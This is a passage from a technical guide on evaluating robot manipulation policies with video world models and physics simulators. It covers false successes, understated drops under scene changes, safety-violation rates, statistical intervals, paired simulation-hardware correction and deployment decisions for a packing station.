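| EnerVerse-AC | 77 (48.1%) |
| DreamTrue before corrective training | 77 (48.1%) |
| DreamDojo | 26 (16.3%) |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 12 (7.5%) |
| DreamTrue after corrective training | 10 (6.3%) |

A likely cause is that public robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations. When a video model can't tell whether the fingers are around a tin or a few millimetres to one side, its best guess is whatever usually happened next in training. Bayes' rule shows how strong this pull can be:

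odds of success = (successes / failures in training) × (probability of the evidence if the grasp succeeds / probability if it misses)

Suppose the image and commands are four times as likely to occur when the grasp misses as when it succeeds. If 95% of the grasps in training succeeded, the odds of success are 19 × ¼ = 4.75, and the model will show the tin rising 83% of the time. If only 60% succeeded, the odds are 1.5 × ¼ = 0.375, and it will show the tin rising 27% of the time.

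Adding failures to the training data should therefore help, but may not be enough. Duan and colleagues made sure that about 20% of the attempts in their own training recordings were failed or clumsy. In the example above, a model trained on data in which 80% of attempts succeeded would still show the tin rising half the time.

Li and colleagues had no real recordings of the outcomes of their altered movements, so they relied on human judgement. People marked faults in about 45,000 generated videos, a vision-language model learned to predict those marks, and further training rewarded DreamTrue for videos with few predicted faults. This cut the number of implausible interactions from 77 to 10. The arm's accuracy in following commands hardly changed (from 0.874 to 0.883 on their measure), another sign that measuring arm accuracy does little to detect invented successes.

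However, a plausible video can still show the wrong outcome. For example, a video of a gripper narrowly missing a fruit can have no visible fault, even if the real gripper would have caught it. GE-Sim 2.0 produced implausible interactions in only 12 of 160 videos, yet its outcomes often disagreed with the real recordings in *WorldOracle*. The two tests used different scenes and video lengths, so their percentages aren't comparable, but a model can evidently do well on one and much worse on the other.

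The team can spot a false success in the video by watching the moment of contact in slow motion. The tin may start to move before the fingers reach it, or rise with a visible gap on one side. The team can also test for this error by shifting the recorded movements from a successful grasp far enough sideways that the fingers close on air. If the tin still rises in the video, the model's prediction is wrong.

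A less artificial test uses failed attempts that the team has recorded under normal conditions. If the model replays the commands from 30 of these failures and 9 end in success, its false-success rate is about 30% for such failures. The rate may differ under new lighting or with new objects.

### A dangerous change judged harmless

An invented success is most harmful when it hides a weakness that appears only after a change in the scene. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven video models for this mistake in closed loop, using RoboTwin, a physics simulator for two-armed robots, as the reference.

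They changed the position, orientation or size of one object in small steps, such as 4 cm or 20 degrees, and ran the policy ten times at each step. Two neighbouring settings could become a test pair if their success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They selected 60 such pairs, 20 for each kind of change, then measured success again with ten new runs per setting in case some of the original drops were due to chance. They then ran the same policy ten times per setting in each video model.

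Order accuracy is the share of pairs of settings in which the same setting is worse in both the video model and RoboTwin. The table's second column comes from rerunning RoboTwin, so it shows how much disagreement chance alone would cause.

| Change | Order accuracy, RoboTwin repeated | Order accuracy, video models | Average error in the size of the change, best video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 100% | 49.1–68.5% | 46 points |
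| Orientation | 95% | 25.6–59.0% | 49 points |
| Size | 100% | 28.8–75.8% | 50 points |

A tie counts as a wrong answer, so a model that predicts the same success rate in both settings scores zero. A score below 50% therefore doesn't mean that a coin toss would do better. The differences between models are uncertain, because with 20 pairs per kind of change, a difference of ten percentage points amounts to only about two pairs.

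Across seven video models and 60 pairs, 400 of the 420 predictions (95.2%) understated the difference in success. For example, one policy picked up a bottle every time when it was turned 60 degrees from its original orientation, but never when it was turned 80 degrees. Two models predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change, and four predicted that success would rise.

That is a serious failure, but the 420 predictions behind the 95.2% figure aren't independent, since all seven models were tested on the same 60 pairs. Zhang and colleagues also selected the pairs for their large drops in success. When actual success falls from 100% to 0%, as it does for the bottle, no prediction can overstate the drop. The set contains no changes chosen for being harmless, so it can't show how often a video model predicts a drop that doesn't happen. If most of the 24 changes on the packing-station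 list are harmless, false alarms might be a bigger nuisance there than understated drops.

These results also don't establish how well video models predict the effects of lighting or backdrops. Turning a bottle changes how the gripper has to approach it and where the fingers touch, and object motion was the weak point in *WorldOracle*. Blue light doesn't change the correct movement, so the video model mainly has to keep the scene blue while the real policy network reacts to it. It might fail at that too, for example by drifting back towards the colours in its training data, but the 60 pairs don't test this.

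*WorldOracle* included new tablecloths and lamps in its test recordings for one robot, but its main scores combine them with new objects and layouts. The Veo study's hardware trials with coloured cloths and soft toys remain more relevant to changes in appearance.

Using RoboTwin as the reference is another limitation. Nobody tried these pairs on a real robot, and the angle at which the grasp starts to fail in RoboTwin could differ from the real one. The finding is best read as a strong warning about using today's video models to find the limits of position, orientation and size.

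One sign of this mistake is that predicted success barely changes across a wide range of settings. To check whether a flat result is meaningful, the team should include a change that must cause failure, such as a tin just beyond the arm's reach or wider than the gripper can open. If the simulator still predicts successes there, its other flat results aren't evidence of robustness. Watching the changed object throughout the video also helps, because if a bottle turns back to a familiar angle, the run no longer tests the new one.

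### Why some scores are too high and others too low

Hickok's physics simulator overestimated every policy's success, while the generated video in the Veo study underestimated it. The earlier formula for an imperfect judge can describe both, if f is now the share of attempts that should fail but succeed in simulation, m the share that should succeed but fail, and P the predicted success rate:

P = f + (1 − m − f) × R

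If f and m are the same in two conditions, the predicted difference between them is

ΔP = (1 − m − f) × ΔR

Both kinds of error shrink the difference. The table compares two hypothetical simulators in a case where the true success rate falls from 90% to 10%.

| Simulator | f | m | Predicted before the change | Predicted after | Predicted drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly invents successes | 0.5 | 0.1 | 86% | 54% | 32 points |
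| Mostly invents failures | 0.1 | 0.5 | 46% | 14% | 32 points |

The first simulator looks accurate under normal conditions but is far too optimistic after the change, while the second looks far too pessimistic under normal conditions but is nearly right afterwards. Both show a drop of 32 points when the real drop is 80, so a simulator that scores policies too low can still underestimate how much a change will hurt performance.

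This affects the simple corrections suggested earlier for physics simulators. In a condition where the robot succeeds 10% of the time, subtracting the predicted drop from the real nominal rate gives 90 − 32 = 58% for both simulators. Scaling the real nominal rate by the predicted proportion gives 57% for the first and 27% for the second. The correction suggested for an imperfect judge would do better here if the two error rates stay similar after the change.

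If f and m stay constant and add up to less than 1, the formula preserves the order of two conditions. Four models got the order wrong for the bottle, so their errors probably differed between the two angles, although with ten runs per setting the wrong order could also be due to chance.

The two kinds of error probably have different causes. Training on successful demonstrations encourages a model to show an object following the gripper. In closed loop, faults in the generated images can mislead the policy, which may then fail before it reaches the object. Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case in a LIBERO task that required a robot to put two groceries in a basket. In the reference simulator, three versions of π0.5 failed to grasp the first item, a can of soup, in 18%, 36% and 26% of attempts. In video from DreamDojo, they failed at that step in 100%, 100% and 98% of attempts.

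Replaying recorded movements can't expose this second problem. That may be why replay tests highlight invented successes, while closed-loop tests can produce scores that are too high or too low. A physics simulator draws each image from its model of the scene, so its images don't deteriorate in the same way. It may still score a policy too high if its simulated contacts let actions succeed that would fail on a real robot. With edited images, a mismatch between camera views lowers the predicted score.

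Video models can also miss a drop in success when their predicted success rates are already near zero. In another LIBERO test, turning a book from 40 to 50 degrees lowered success from 100% to 70% in the reference simulator, but three video models predicted 0% at both angles. Across all three kinds of change on LIBERO, no video model had an order accuracy above 17.5%.

A team should first compare the policy's success rates in simulation and on the real robot under nominal conditions. If the policy succeeds 65% of the time on the robot but 5% in simulation, the team can't learn much from the simulation about which changes are harmful. If the simulated rate is 98%, the simulation may also produce false successes under the changed conditions.

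### The right score for the wrong reason

Even when a simulation predicts the right success rate, the policy may fail at a different point in the task than it does on hardware. One RoboTwin task is to arrange three blocks from large to small. The table shows where a policy called FastWAM failed on this task, as a share of all attempts. The last column gives the total across all stages.

| Where the policy ran | Grasping the small block | Placing a block | All stages |
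|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin | 66% | 16% | 88% |
| Video from A2World | 20% | 44% | 90% |
| Video from DreamDojo | 6% | 46% | 76% |

Video from A2World predicts the policy's failure rate almost exactly. But a team that used the video to decide which demonstrations to add would record more of placing blocks, when the policy mainly struggles to pick up the small block.

Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for five policies on 20 tasks, with 50 attempts per policy and task in RoboTwin and corresponding attempts in the video models. Two experts labelled every failure by the stage at which it became decisive and by whether it was a planning failure, such as going for the wrong object, or an execution failure, such as dropping the right one. To measure how much the results vary by chance, the team reran the policies in RoboTwin from the same starting scenes.

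| Measure | RoboTwin repeated | Video models |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the frequency of each failure type | 6.1 points | 15.9–33.5 points |
| Total error over all stages (0 is best, 2 is worst) | 0.094 | 0.633–0.817 |
| Correlation across policies, success rates | 0.942 | −0.307 to 0.597 |
| Correlation across policies, failure types | 0.814 | −0.102 to 0.402 |
| Correlation across policies, failure stages | 0.903 | −0.123 to 0.095 |

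DW05, the video model with the best correlation for success (0.597), had a correlation of only 0.052 for failure stages. It gave some indication of which policies were better, but almost none of where each one tended to fail.

The first two measures exaggerate how often the reasons are wrong, because they count failures as a share of all attempts. Suppose a policy drops the tin in 20% of real attempts and never fails in any other way, while a video model shows it dropping the tin in 60% of attempts. The model has the reason right every time, but the error is 40 points for execution failures and zero for planning failures, which averages to 20. Comparing each reason's share of failures alone would be more informative. The block-arranging example avoids this problem because RoboTwin and A2World have nearly the same overall failure rate.

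Zhang and colleagues also ran a real G1 humanoid on two tasks, sweeping up rubbish and putting clothes in a basket, using four versions of the policy for each. The average error in failure types ranged from 9.2 to 23.6 points across six video models. A2World had the best correlation for failure stages in sweeping (0.467), but only 0.055 for collecting clothes. They didn't repeat the G1 runs, so it isn't clear how much of this disagreement would occur between two sets of real trials.

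The labels also describe only what an expert can see. Two dropped tins may look alike even if one slipped because the grip was too weak and the other because the fingers closed too near the rim. Matching labels therefore don't prove that the failures had the same cause.

The packing-station team can check for this mistake using recordings it already has. It can mark the stage at which each failed nominal attempt went wrong, both on the robot and in simulation, and compare the results. If the real robot mostly misses the tin while the simulated robot mostly drops it beside the box, the simulation is a poor guide to which demonstrations to record next. Fifty attempts at an 80% success rate include only about ten failures, so the comparison may have to use broad stages, such as before and after the grasp.

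### The right ranking with the wrong rate of harm

In *MANIGUARD*, simulated and real results agreed closely on task success (a correlation of 0.91) but hardly at all on safety violations (0.09). The paper covers 200 household tasks and scores safety separately from success. A program checks the simulated scene at every step for broken rules, such as knocking over a nearby object or lifting a jar before closing it. The attempt continues after a violation, so a policy can finish the task and still fail on safety.

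Even in the simulator, a policy can complete a task without doing it safely. After fine-tuning on the benchmark's demonstrations, π0 and π0.5 succeeded at nearly the same rate (32.0% and 31.8% of attempts), but their violation rates were 23.8% and 17.5%. Across the four fine-tuned policies, between 6% and 21% of successful attempts broke a rule.

A policy can also appear safe because it does nothing. Before fine-tuning, three policies avoided violations in 78–83% of attempts but completed at most 1.8% of tasks. In at least half of the attempts that looked safe, the robot never touched any object that mattered to the task. In *MANIGUARD*, violations count against the policy only after such a contact, so the overall rate splits into two parts:

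violation rate = P(contact) × P(violation, given contact)

For π0.5, this was roughly 41% × 54% = 22% before fine-tuning and 84% × 21% = 18% afterwards. The overall rates are fairly close, although the fine-tuned policy is much safer whenever it touches something.

How often a policy touches the tins and how often a touch leads to a violation can both differ between simulation and reality. If the policy touches the tins in 40% of simulated attempts and 90% of real ones, and a quarter of those attempts lead to a violation in both cases, the predicted violation rate is 10% and the real rate is 22.5%.

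The risk after contact is also hard to simulate. The arm can put a tin in the box whether or not it brushes a glass on the way, so small errors in its path may leave the success rate unchanged. Whether the glass falls may depend on a few millimetres in that path, the glass's weight and the friction beneath it. Rules about the order of steps, such as closing the jar before lifting it, depend more on which actions the policy takes. Simulated results for these rules may therefore carry over to hardware better than results for rules about spilling or toppling, but the overall correlation doesn't separate the two.

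The correlation of 0.09 may not hold for every simulator. *MANIGUARD* matched its simulated and real scenes only approximately, so a careful copy of one workplace might give a higher correlation. A low correlation can also arise when the real violation rates are close together, and it doesn't show whether simulation tends to overestimate or underestimate harm.

The clearest warning sign is a condition that appears safer while the policy gets less done. Suppose the predicted violation rate falls from 20% under normal light to 8% under blue light, but the share of attempts in which the robot touches something also falls, from 90% to 30%. The violation rate among attempts with contact then rises from 22% to 27%. The team should therefore report the contact rate alongside the violation rate.

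A red-teaming study should vary the simulator's guessed masses and friction values within plausible limits. If this moves the predicted rate of toppled glasses from 5% to 20%, the simulation results don't establish that rate, however well they predict success.

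## Checking predictions with hardware trials and deciding where to deploy

The packing-station team now has simulated forecasts and good reasons to distrust some of them, so it books time on the real robot. At a minute per trial, trying each of the 24 single changes ten times would take four hours, plus the time to rearrange the scene. A team that can set up all of those conditions should try them all. Trying the 264 double changes ten times each would take 44 hours, so the team has to use the forecasts to help decide which ones to try.

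### How much a few trials can show

Suppose the robot succeeds in 63 of 70 trials, which is 90%. An exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of true success rates that fit this result. For k successes, the ends of the 95% interval are the rates p_low and p_high at which

P(X ≥ k | p_low) = 0.025 and P(X ≤ k | p_high) = 0.025

For this example, with 90% success, NVIDIA gives an interval of 80.5% to 95.9%. If the true success rate were 80.5%, a result this good or better would happen only one time in 40, and if it were 95.9%, a result this bad or worse would be just as rare. With the same 90% success over 1,030 trials, the interval narrows to 88.0–91.8%.

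Most hardware studies run far fewer trials than that. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which presents a statistical test for comparing policies, manipulation studies often run only 10–60 trials and often don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. The table gives exact 95% intervals for some typical results.

| Observed success | 10 trials | 20 trials | 50 trials | 100 trials |
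|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19–81% | 27–73% | 36–64% | 40–60% |
| 90% | 55–100% | 68–99% | 78–97% | 82–95% |
| 100% | 69–100% | 83–100% | 93–100% | 96–100% |

*RoboLab* recommends at least 100 attempts for a claim about a single task. The same applies to a claim about a single condition, though a red team can often use fewer because it is looking for large drops in performance.

Comparing two conditions takes more trials than people tend to expect. If the robot succeeds in 13 of 20 trials under normal light and 8 of 20 under blue light, its observed success rate drops from 65% to 40%. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in five even if the light made no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of that size, the team would need about 60 trials in each condition.

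Rare harms are even harder to measure. If the arm never touches a person's hand in 50 trials, the true rate of contact could still be as high as 7%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials with no contact.

These figures assume that the trials are independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), on simulated industrial tasks, warns that this fails when a robot does one job after another without a reset, because each job starts with whatever mess the last one left. If the robot knocks over a tin in its third job, the tin may get in the way of the next seven. The paper therefore recommends counting whole runs, or allowing for the dependence between jobs. With m jobs per run and a correlation of ρ between the outcomes of jobs in the same run, the number of independent trials that the jobs are worth is roughly

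total jobs / (1 + (m − 1) ρ)

With ten runs of ten jobs and ρ = 0.2, the 100 jobs are worth about 36 independent trials.

The same problem arises when all 50 trials follow a single lamp setup, since they test only one lamp position. Setting up the lamp five times and running ten trials each time is better. Alternating blocks of changed and nominal trials also helps, because otherwise gripper pad wear during the day could be mistaken for an effect of the lamp.

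The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a careful protocol from the Toyota Research Institute, with 50 hardware and 200 simulated rollouts for each combination of task, policy and condition. Policies run in random order, and the evaluation is blind. For a red team, blind scoring should mean that whoever marks a trial as a success or failure doesn't know the forecast.

The survey reports that giving partial credit cut the number of hardware trials by about 45% in a sequential test, which allows the team to check results as they come in and stop early. In one comparison, the test needed 18 trials to establish a difference with graded scores and 80 with success-or-failure scoring. Graded scores can help show whether blue light makes the policy worse, but they don't give the success rate. The team also needs a test designed for early stopping, because an ordinary 95% interval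 loses its guaranteed coverage if the team keeps adding trials until it gets the result it wants.

### Why a high correlation can be weak evidence

A correlation between forecasts and hardware results has its own margin of error, which depends on how many policies or conditions the study compared. Fisher's approximation for Pearson's r converts it to

z = ½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n points. Converting the ends of the interval for z back to correlations gives an interval for r.

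| Points compared | Observed correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 conditions | 0.86 | −0.58 to nearly 1 |
| 5 policies | 0.90 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 12 conditions | 0.80 | 0.42 to 0.94 |

The first row matches the comparison for Policy A in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. Fisher's formula gives only a rough approximation with four points, but a more accurate formula would not make the evidence strong.

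Adding simulated rollouts doesn't solve this. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) first ran each policy in simulation from the same starting positions as on the robot, which left wide intervals. Running 200 simulated starts per policy made the simulated success rates much more precise, but the hardware rates remained as uncertain as before and the number of policies compared didn't change.

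A correlation is also weak evidence about conditions the study didn't sample. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations on four tasks, with 20 starting arrangements per task. But those arrangements came from the range its video model had trained on, so the results support choosing between policies under familiar conditions.

Chance also limits how high a correlation any simulator can reach, because even a second round of trials on the same robot would not reproduce the first exactly. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their RoboTwin runs, the correlation was 0.942, so chance explains little of the best video model's lower correlation of 0.597.

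A red team can estimate the limit for its own hardware trials. Let V be the variance of the true success rates across conditions, and let E be the average of R(1 − R)/N, the sampling variance with N trials per condition. Then

correlation between two rounds of trials ≈ V / (V + E)

A perfect forecast has no sampling error of its own, so its correlation with one round is about the square root of this.

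The four conditions in the earlier invented example have true success rates of 0.65, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.10. With 20 trials per condition, the results of two rounds would correlate at about 0.82, and a perfect forecast would correlate with the results of one round at about 0.91. With five trials per condition, these correlations fall to 0.54 and 0.73. A forecasting method that scores 0.73 against five-trial results might therefore be perfect, and a score of 0.95 would probably be due to luck.

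### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Hardware trials can also correct a simulator's forecasts. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method called SureSim for doing this. The team runs many scenes in simulation only, and a smaller random selection of scenes both in simulation and on the robot. In the simpler of their two versions, the estimate of real success is

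estimate = (1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i)

The first term is the average score f over N simulated scenes. The second is the average difference between the real score Y and the simulated score f over n paired scenes. If the simulated scores are too high on average, the second term is negative and lowers the estimate. The method comes from prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique for combining many easily obtained predictions with a few reliable measurements.

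Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of 1,000 simulated rollouts. In 50 further scenes, run in both places, it succeeds 35 times on the robot and 31 times in simulation. The estimate is

0.60 + (35 − 31)/50 = 0.68

The hardware trials alone would give 0.70. The standard error of the combined estimate is approximately

√( Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n )

and it depends on how often the real and simulated outcomes disagree within a pair.

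| Pairs that disagree, out of 50 | Standard error | Equivalent number of hardware-only trials |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.070 | 43 |
| 10 | 0.064 | 51 |
| 6 | 0.050 | 84 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 123 |

The standard error from the 50 hardware trials alone is 0.065. With six disagreements, adding the simulation improves the estimate as much as 34 more hardware trials would. With 10, the simulation adds almost nothing, and with 12 it makes the estimate worse.

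The totals are the same in every row, with the simulator recording only four fewer successes than the robot, so its average score is close to the real one. But simulation can save hardware trials only if the policy fails in the same scenes there as it does on the robot. If the simulated and real outcomes were independent, about 23 pairs would disagree and the standard error would be 0.096.

To improve the agreement between simulation and hardware, Badithela and colleagues recommend giving the policy the same random seed in simulation as on the robot, so that it starts from the same noise. They also recommend replacing each simulated attempt with the average of 20, with the object placed at slightly different points in a 2 cm square around its real position. A tiny placement error is then less likely to turn a simulated success into a failure.

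The method was tested on a real robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The tests used two policies, a diffusion policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate and π0 fine-tuned to put seven kinds of object in a box. Both were scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit allowed. Each experiment used 60 pairs and 700 to about 2,100 additional simulated scores.

| Experiment | Correlation within pairs | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Hardware trials saved |
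|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The last row shows that a simulator can be useless for this purpose even when its average is nearly right. Without the hardest position, π0 scored 0.983 on the robot and 0.932 in simulation. The remaining real scores varied so little that the simulator couldn't predict any of the variation, and subtracting its scores only added noise. The simulator should be used only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do.

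The savings are smaller than the variances suggest. For the diffusion policy, variances of 0.054 and 0.104 would allow a saving of almost half. Badithela and colleagues chose intervals that are guaranteed to be valid for any number of trials, and these are wider than the usual approximations. A "trial" can also include more than one attempt. For the diffusion policy, each of the 60 real scores is the average of five attempts with one object, for a total of 300 attempts.

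### Pairs must come from the conditions being forecast

The guarantee holds only if the paired scenes are a random sample of the scenes the estimate covers. Pairs from nominal conditions therefore do not correct forecasts for off-nominal ones. Suppose 50 pairs under normal light show that the simulator underestimates the success rate by 8 points, and it predicts 40% success in low sun. Adding 8 points would give 48%, but the real rate could be 15% if the simulator renders low sun badly.

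Even a modest mismatch between the paired objects and the additional simulated ones can shift the estimate. Badithela and colleagues had simulated copies of only 120 real objects, so they took the additional simulated objects from a public library. In the experiment with four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.825 on hardware, 0.820 in simulation on the paired scenes, and 0.772 in simulation on the library objects. The formula gives 0.772 + 0.825 − 0.820 = 0.777, about 5 points below the hardware result, because the library objects were harder in simulation.

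The packing-station team can collect pairs in low sun if it wants to forecast success there, or draw pairs from all conditions in proportion to how often they occur if it wants to forecast average success at the station. With the second approach, if low sun accounts for a tenth of working hours, about five of 50 pairs will be in low sun. That is enough to correct the overall average, but far too few to forecast success in low sun reliably.

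Trials chosen because the forecast looked bad are not a random sample, so the team can't simply put them into the formula. It can still use them if a random draw picked the scenes with known probabilities. For M simulated scenes, where scene i had a chance p_i of going to the robot, the estimate becomes

(1/M) Σ f_i + (1/M) Σ (Y_i − f_i)/p_i

with the second sum running only over the scenes that went to the robot. Dividing by p_i gives more weight to scenes that were unlikely to be picked. Every scene needs some chance of selection, including the ones that look safe.

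### Choosing which conditions to try on the robot

Suppose the simulator predicts that 40 of the 264 double changes will be harmful and the other 224 safe. The obvious ones to try on hardware are the predicted worst cases, starting with those most common at the station. These trials show whether the predicted weaknesses are real, but they can't reveal weaknesses the simulator missed. In *WorldFailBench*, video models nearly always understated large drops, which is a strong reason to look for misses too.

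The team should therefore test a random sample of the predicted safe conditions. If 22 of the 224 are harmful, a sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one. Even if all 20 are safe, up to about 36 of the 224 could still be harmful.

Ten trials per condition are enough for this screening. If the team flags any condition with five or fewer successes, it will catch 99% of conditions with a true success rate of 20% and 83% of those with a true rate of 40%. It will wrongly flag only 3% of conditions with a true rate of 80%. As with the conditions found by an automated search, the team then needs fresh trials to estimate the success rate in the flagged ones, because some will have scored below their true rate by chance.

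For factors that vary continuously, such as an object's position, the results so far can guide the choice of the next trial. Liao and colleagues fit a statistical model that predicts the score at every setting and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. One of their models, a Gaussian process, treats the similarity of two settings x and x′ as

k(x, x′) = σ² exp( − Σ_i (x_i − x′_i)² / ℓ_i² )

where σ² sets the overall scale. The model learns a length ℓ_i for each factor. A short length means that a small change in that factor can make a big difference to the score, so the model stays uncertain until it has results from close by. After 30 random trials, the next trial goes wherever it is expected to be most informative. The version that did best overall replaces the Gaussian process with several small neural networks and picks settings on which they disagree.

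With a budget of 100 trials, this method typically matched the accuracy of random selection with 20 to 40 fewer trials. Liao and colleagues had already run every setting on the robot, so they tested the selection by replaying the recorded results. They counted every trial as the same amount of work, but moving a tin takes seconds and changing the bench height may take half an hour. The method is also designed to map the whole range accurately, but a red team may prefer to run more trials near the settings where the policy starts to fail.

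Props like those in the Veo study make it possible to test hazards. At the packing station, a dummy hand can stand in for a person's, and a blunt plastic knife for a sharp one. The prop has to look real on camera, because the policy might treat a bright orange plastic knife as a toy. It also needs the right weight and stiffness if the result depends on contact. Because a dummy hand doesn't move, it can show whether the arm would reach a hand lying still on the bench, but not what would happen when someone pulls their hand away.

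### Deploy, restrict, retrain or test further

The team should set its requirements before the trials, because it is easy to relax them after seeing the results. Suppose the packing station needs a success rate of at least 75% in each condition, and the team runs 50 new trials in three of them.

| Condition | Successes | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary daylight | 47 of 50 | 83–99% | Deploy |
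| Low sun | 24 of 50 | 34–63% | Restrict or retrain |
| Higher bench | 41 of 50 | 69–91% | Test further |

The whole interval is above 75% in daylight and below 75% in low sun. For the higher bench, the observed rate is 82%, but the true rate could be under 75%. If success stays at 82%, it will take about 160 trials in total to bring the whole interval above 75%. The team might decide that lowering the bench is easier.

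With many conditions, some intervals will miss the true rate by chance. Among 24 intervals at the 95% level, one or two may miss on average. If a single mistake would be serious, the team can use 99.8% intervals, which keep the chance of any miss among the 24 to about 5% at most.

An average over the whole site can hide a serious problem. If low sun occurs 10% of the time and ordinary daylight the rest, overall success is 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 48% = 89%. That is well above the requirement, but the robot would fail about half the time in low sun.

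Safety needs a separate requirement. If the arm never touches the dummy hand in 50 trials, the true contact rate could still be 7%, which is far too high for a robot working beside people. No realistic number of trials would justify relying on the policy alone to keep them safe. A barrier or a sensor that stops the arm would protect them whatever the policy does.

The requirement also determines which forecast errors matter. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) argues for judging a simulator mainly by whether it leads to the same conclusions as trials on the robot, including which kinds of change cause failures. If the forecast success rate for low sun was 60% and the real rate is 48%, the forecast is 12 points off, but both rates are below the requirement, so the decision not to deploy is still right. A forecast of 80% where the real rate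 is 70% is only 10 points off, but it would lead to deploying the robot in a condition where it doesn't meet the requirement.

Restricting the robot works only if something reliably keeps it out of the bad condition. A window blind blocks low sun, and bolting down the tripod keeps the camera from shifting. If the rule is to stop work when the sun is low, a light sensor is more dependable than a busy worker's judgement.

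If the team retrains instead, it should keep some of the harmful conditions out of the new training data. Otherwise it can't tell whether the policy has become more robust in general or has learned only the scenes it was trained on. Majumdar and colleagues retrained with blue light and a blue table covering, then also tested red and green versions. The packing-station team could record demonstrations in four o'clock light and save five o'clock light for testing. A held-out condition is no longer a fair test once the team has used it to choose between retrained versions, so the team should keep one for the end.

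Like Zha and colleagues, Liao and colleagues found that the worst-scoring settings aren't always the best places for new demonstrations. In some settings, the policy did worse after retraining despite the extra data. The retrained policy therefore needs new trials in nominal conditions as well as in the conditions that prompted the retraining. It also needs new pairs of simulated and hardware trials, since Wan and colleagues point out that SureSim's correction would have to be recalculated after retraining.

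### What a red-team report must state

Someone who has to decide whether to switch the robot on should be able to check the decision from the report. It should therefore state:

- **The policy and set-up:** the exact version of the policy, the arm, the cameras and the software settings.
- **The conditions:** the range of each factor, where that range came from, how often the condition occurs at the site, and which plausible conditions the team left out.
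- **The forecasts:** the method, its settings and the predicted success rate for each condition, all recorded before the hardware trials.
- **The choice of trials:** which conditions the team picked for their poor forecasts and which it picked at random from the apparently safe ones.
- **The results:** successes and independent trials for each condition, with intervals, and the number of times the team set up the condition.
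- **The errors in both directions:** harmful conditions that the forecast called safe, and safe ones that it called harmful.
- **The scoring:** the rule for success, who or what applied it, and how often two people agreed. If a model judged generated videos, the report needs its error rates on generated videos.
- **Safety:** violations separately from task failures, with the share of attempts in which the robot touched anything and any props used.
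- **The decision:** the requirement, the restrictions, the conditions kept out of retraining, and the changes that would make new trials necessary.

Wan and colleagues include several of these in their list of nine measures for judging robot evaluations, among them the number of independent rollouts behind every success rate. With that number, a reader can work out the interval even if the report omits it.

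For low sun, the entry might read: "We recorded a forecast of 60% success before testing. The robot succeeded in 24 of 50 trials over five afternoons (34–63%), and most failures were missed grasps on the steel bench. It did not meet the 75% requirement, so it may run only with the blind closed. We will repeat the trials if the policy, either camera or the bench surface changes."
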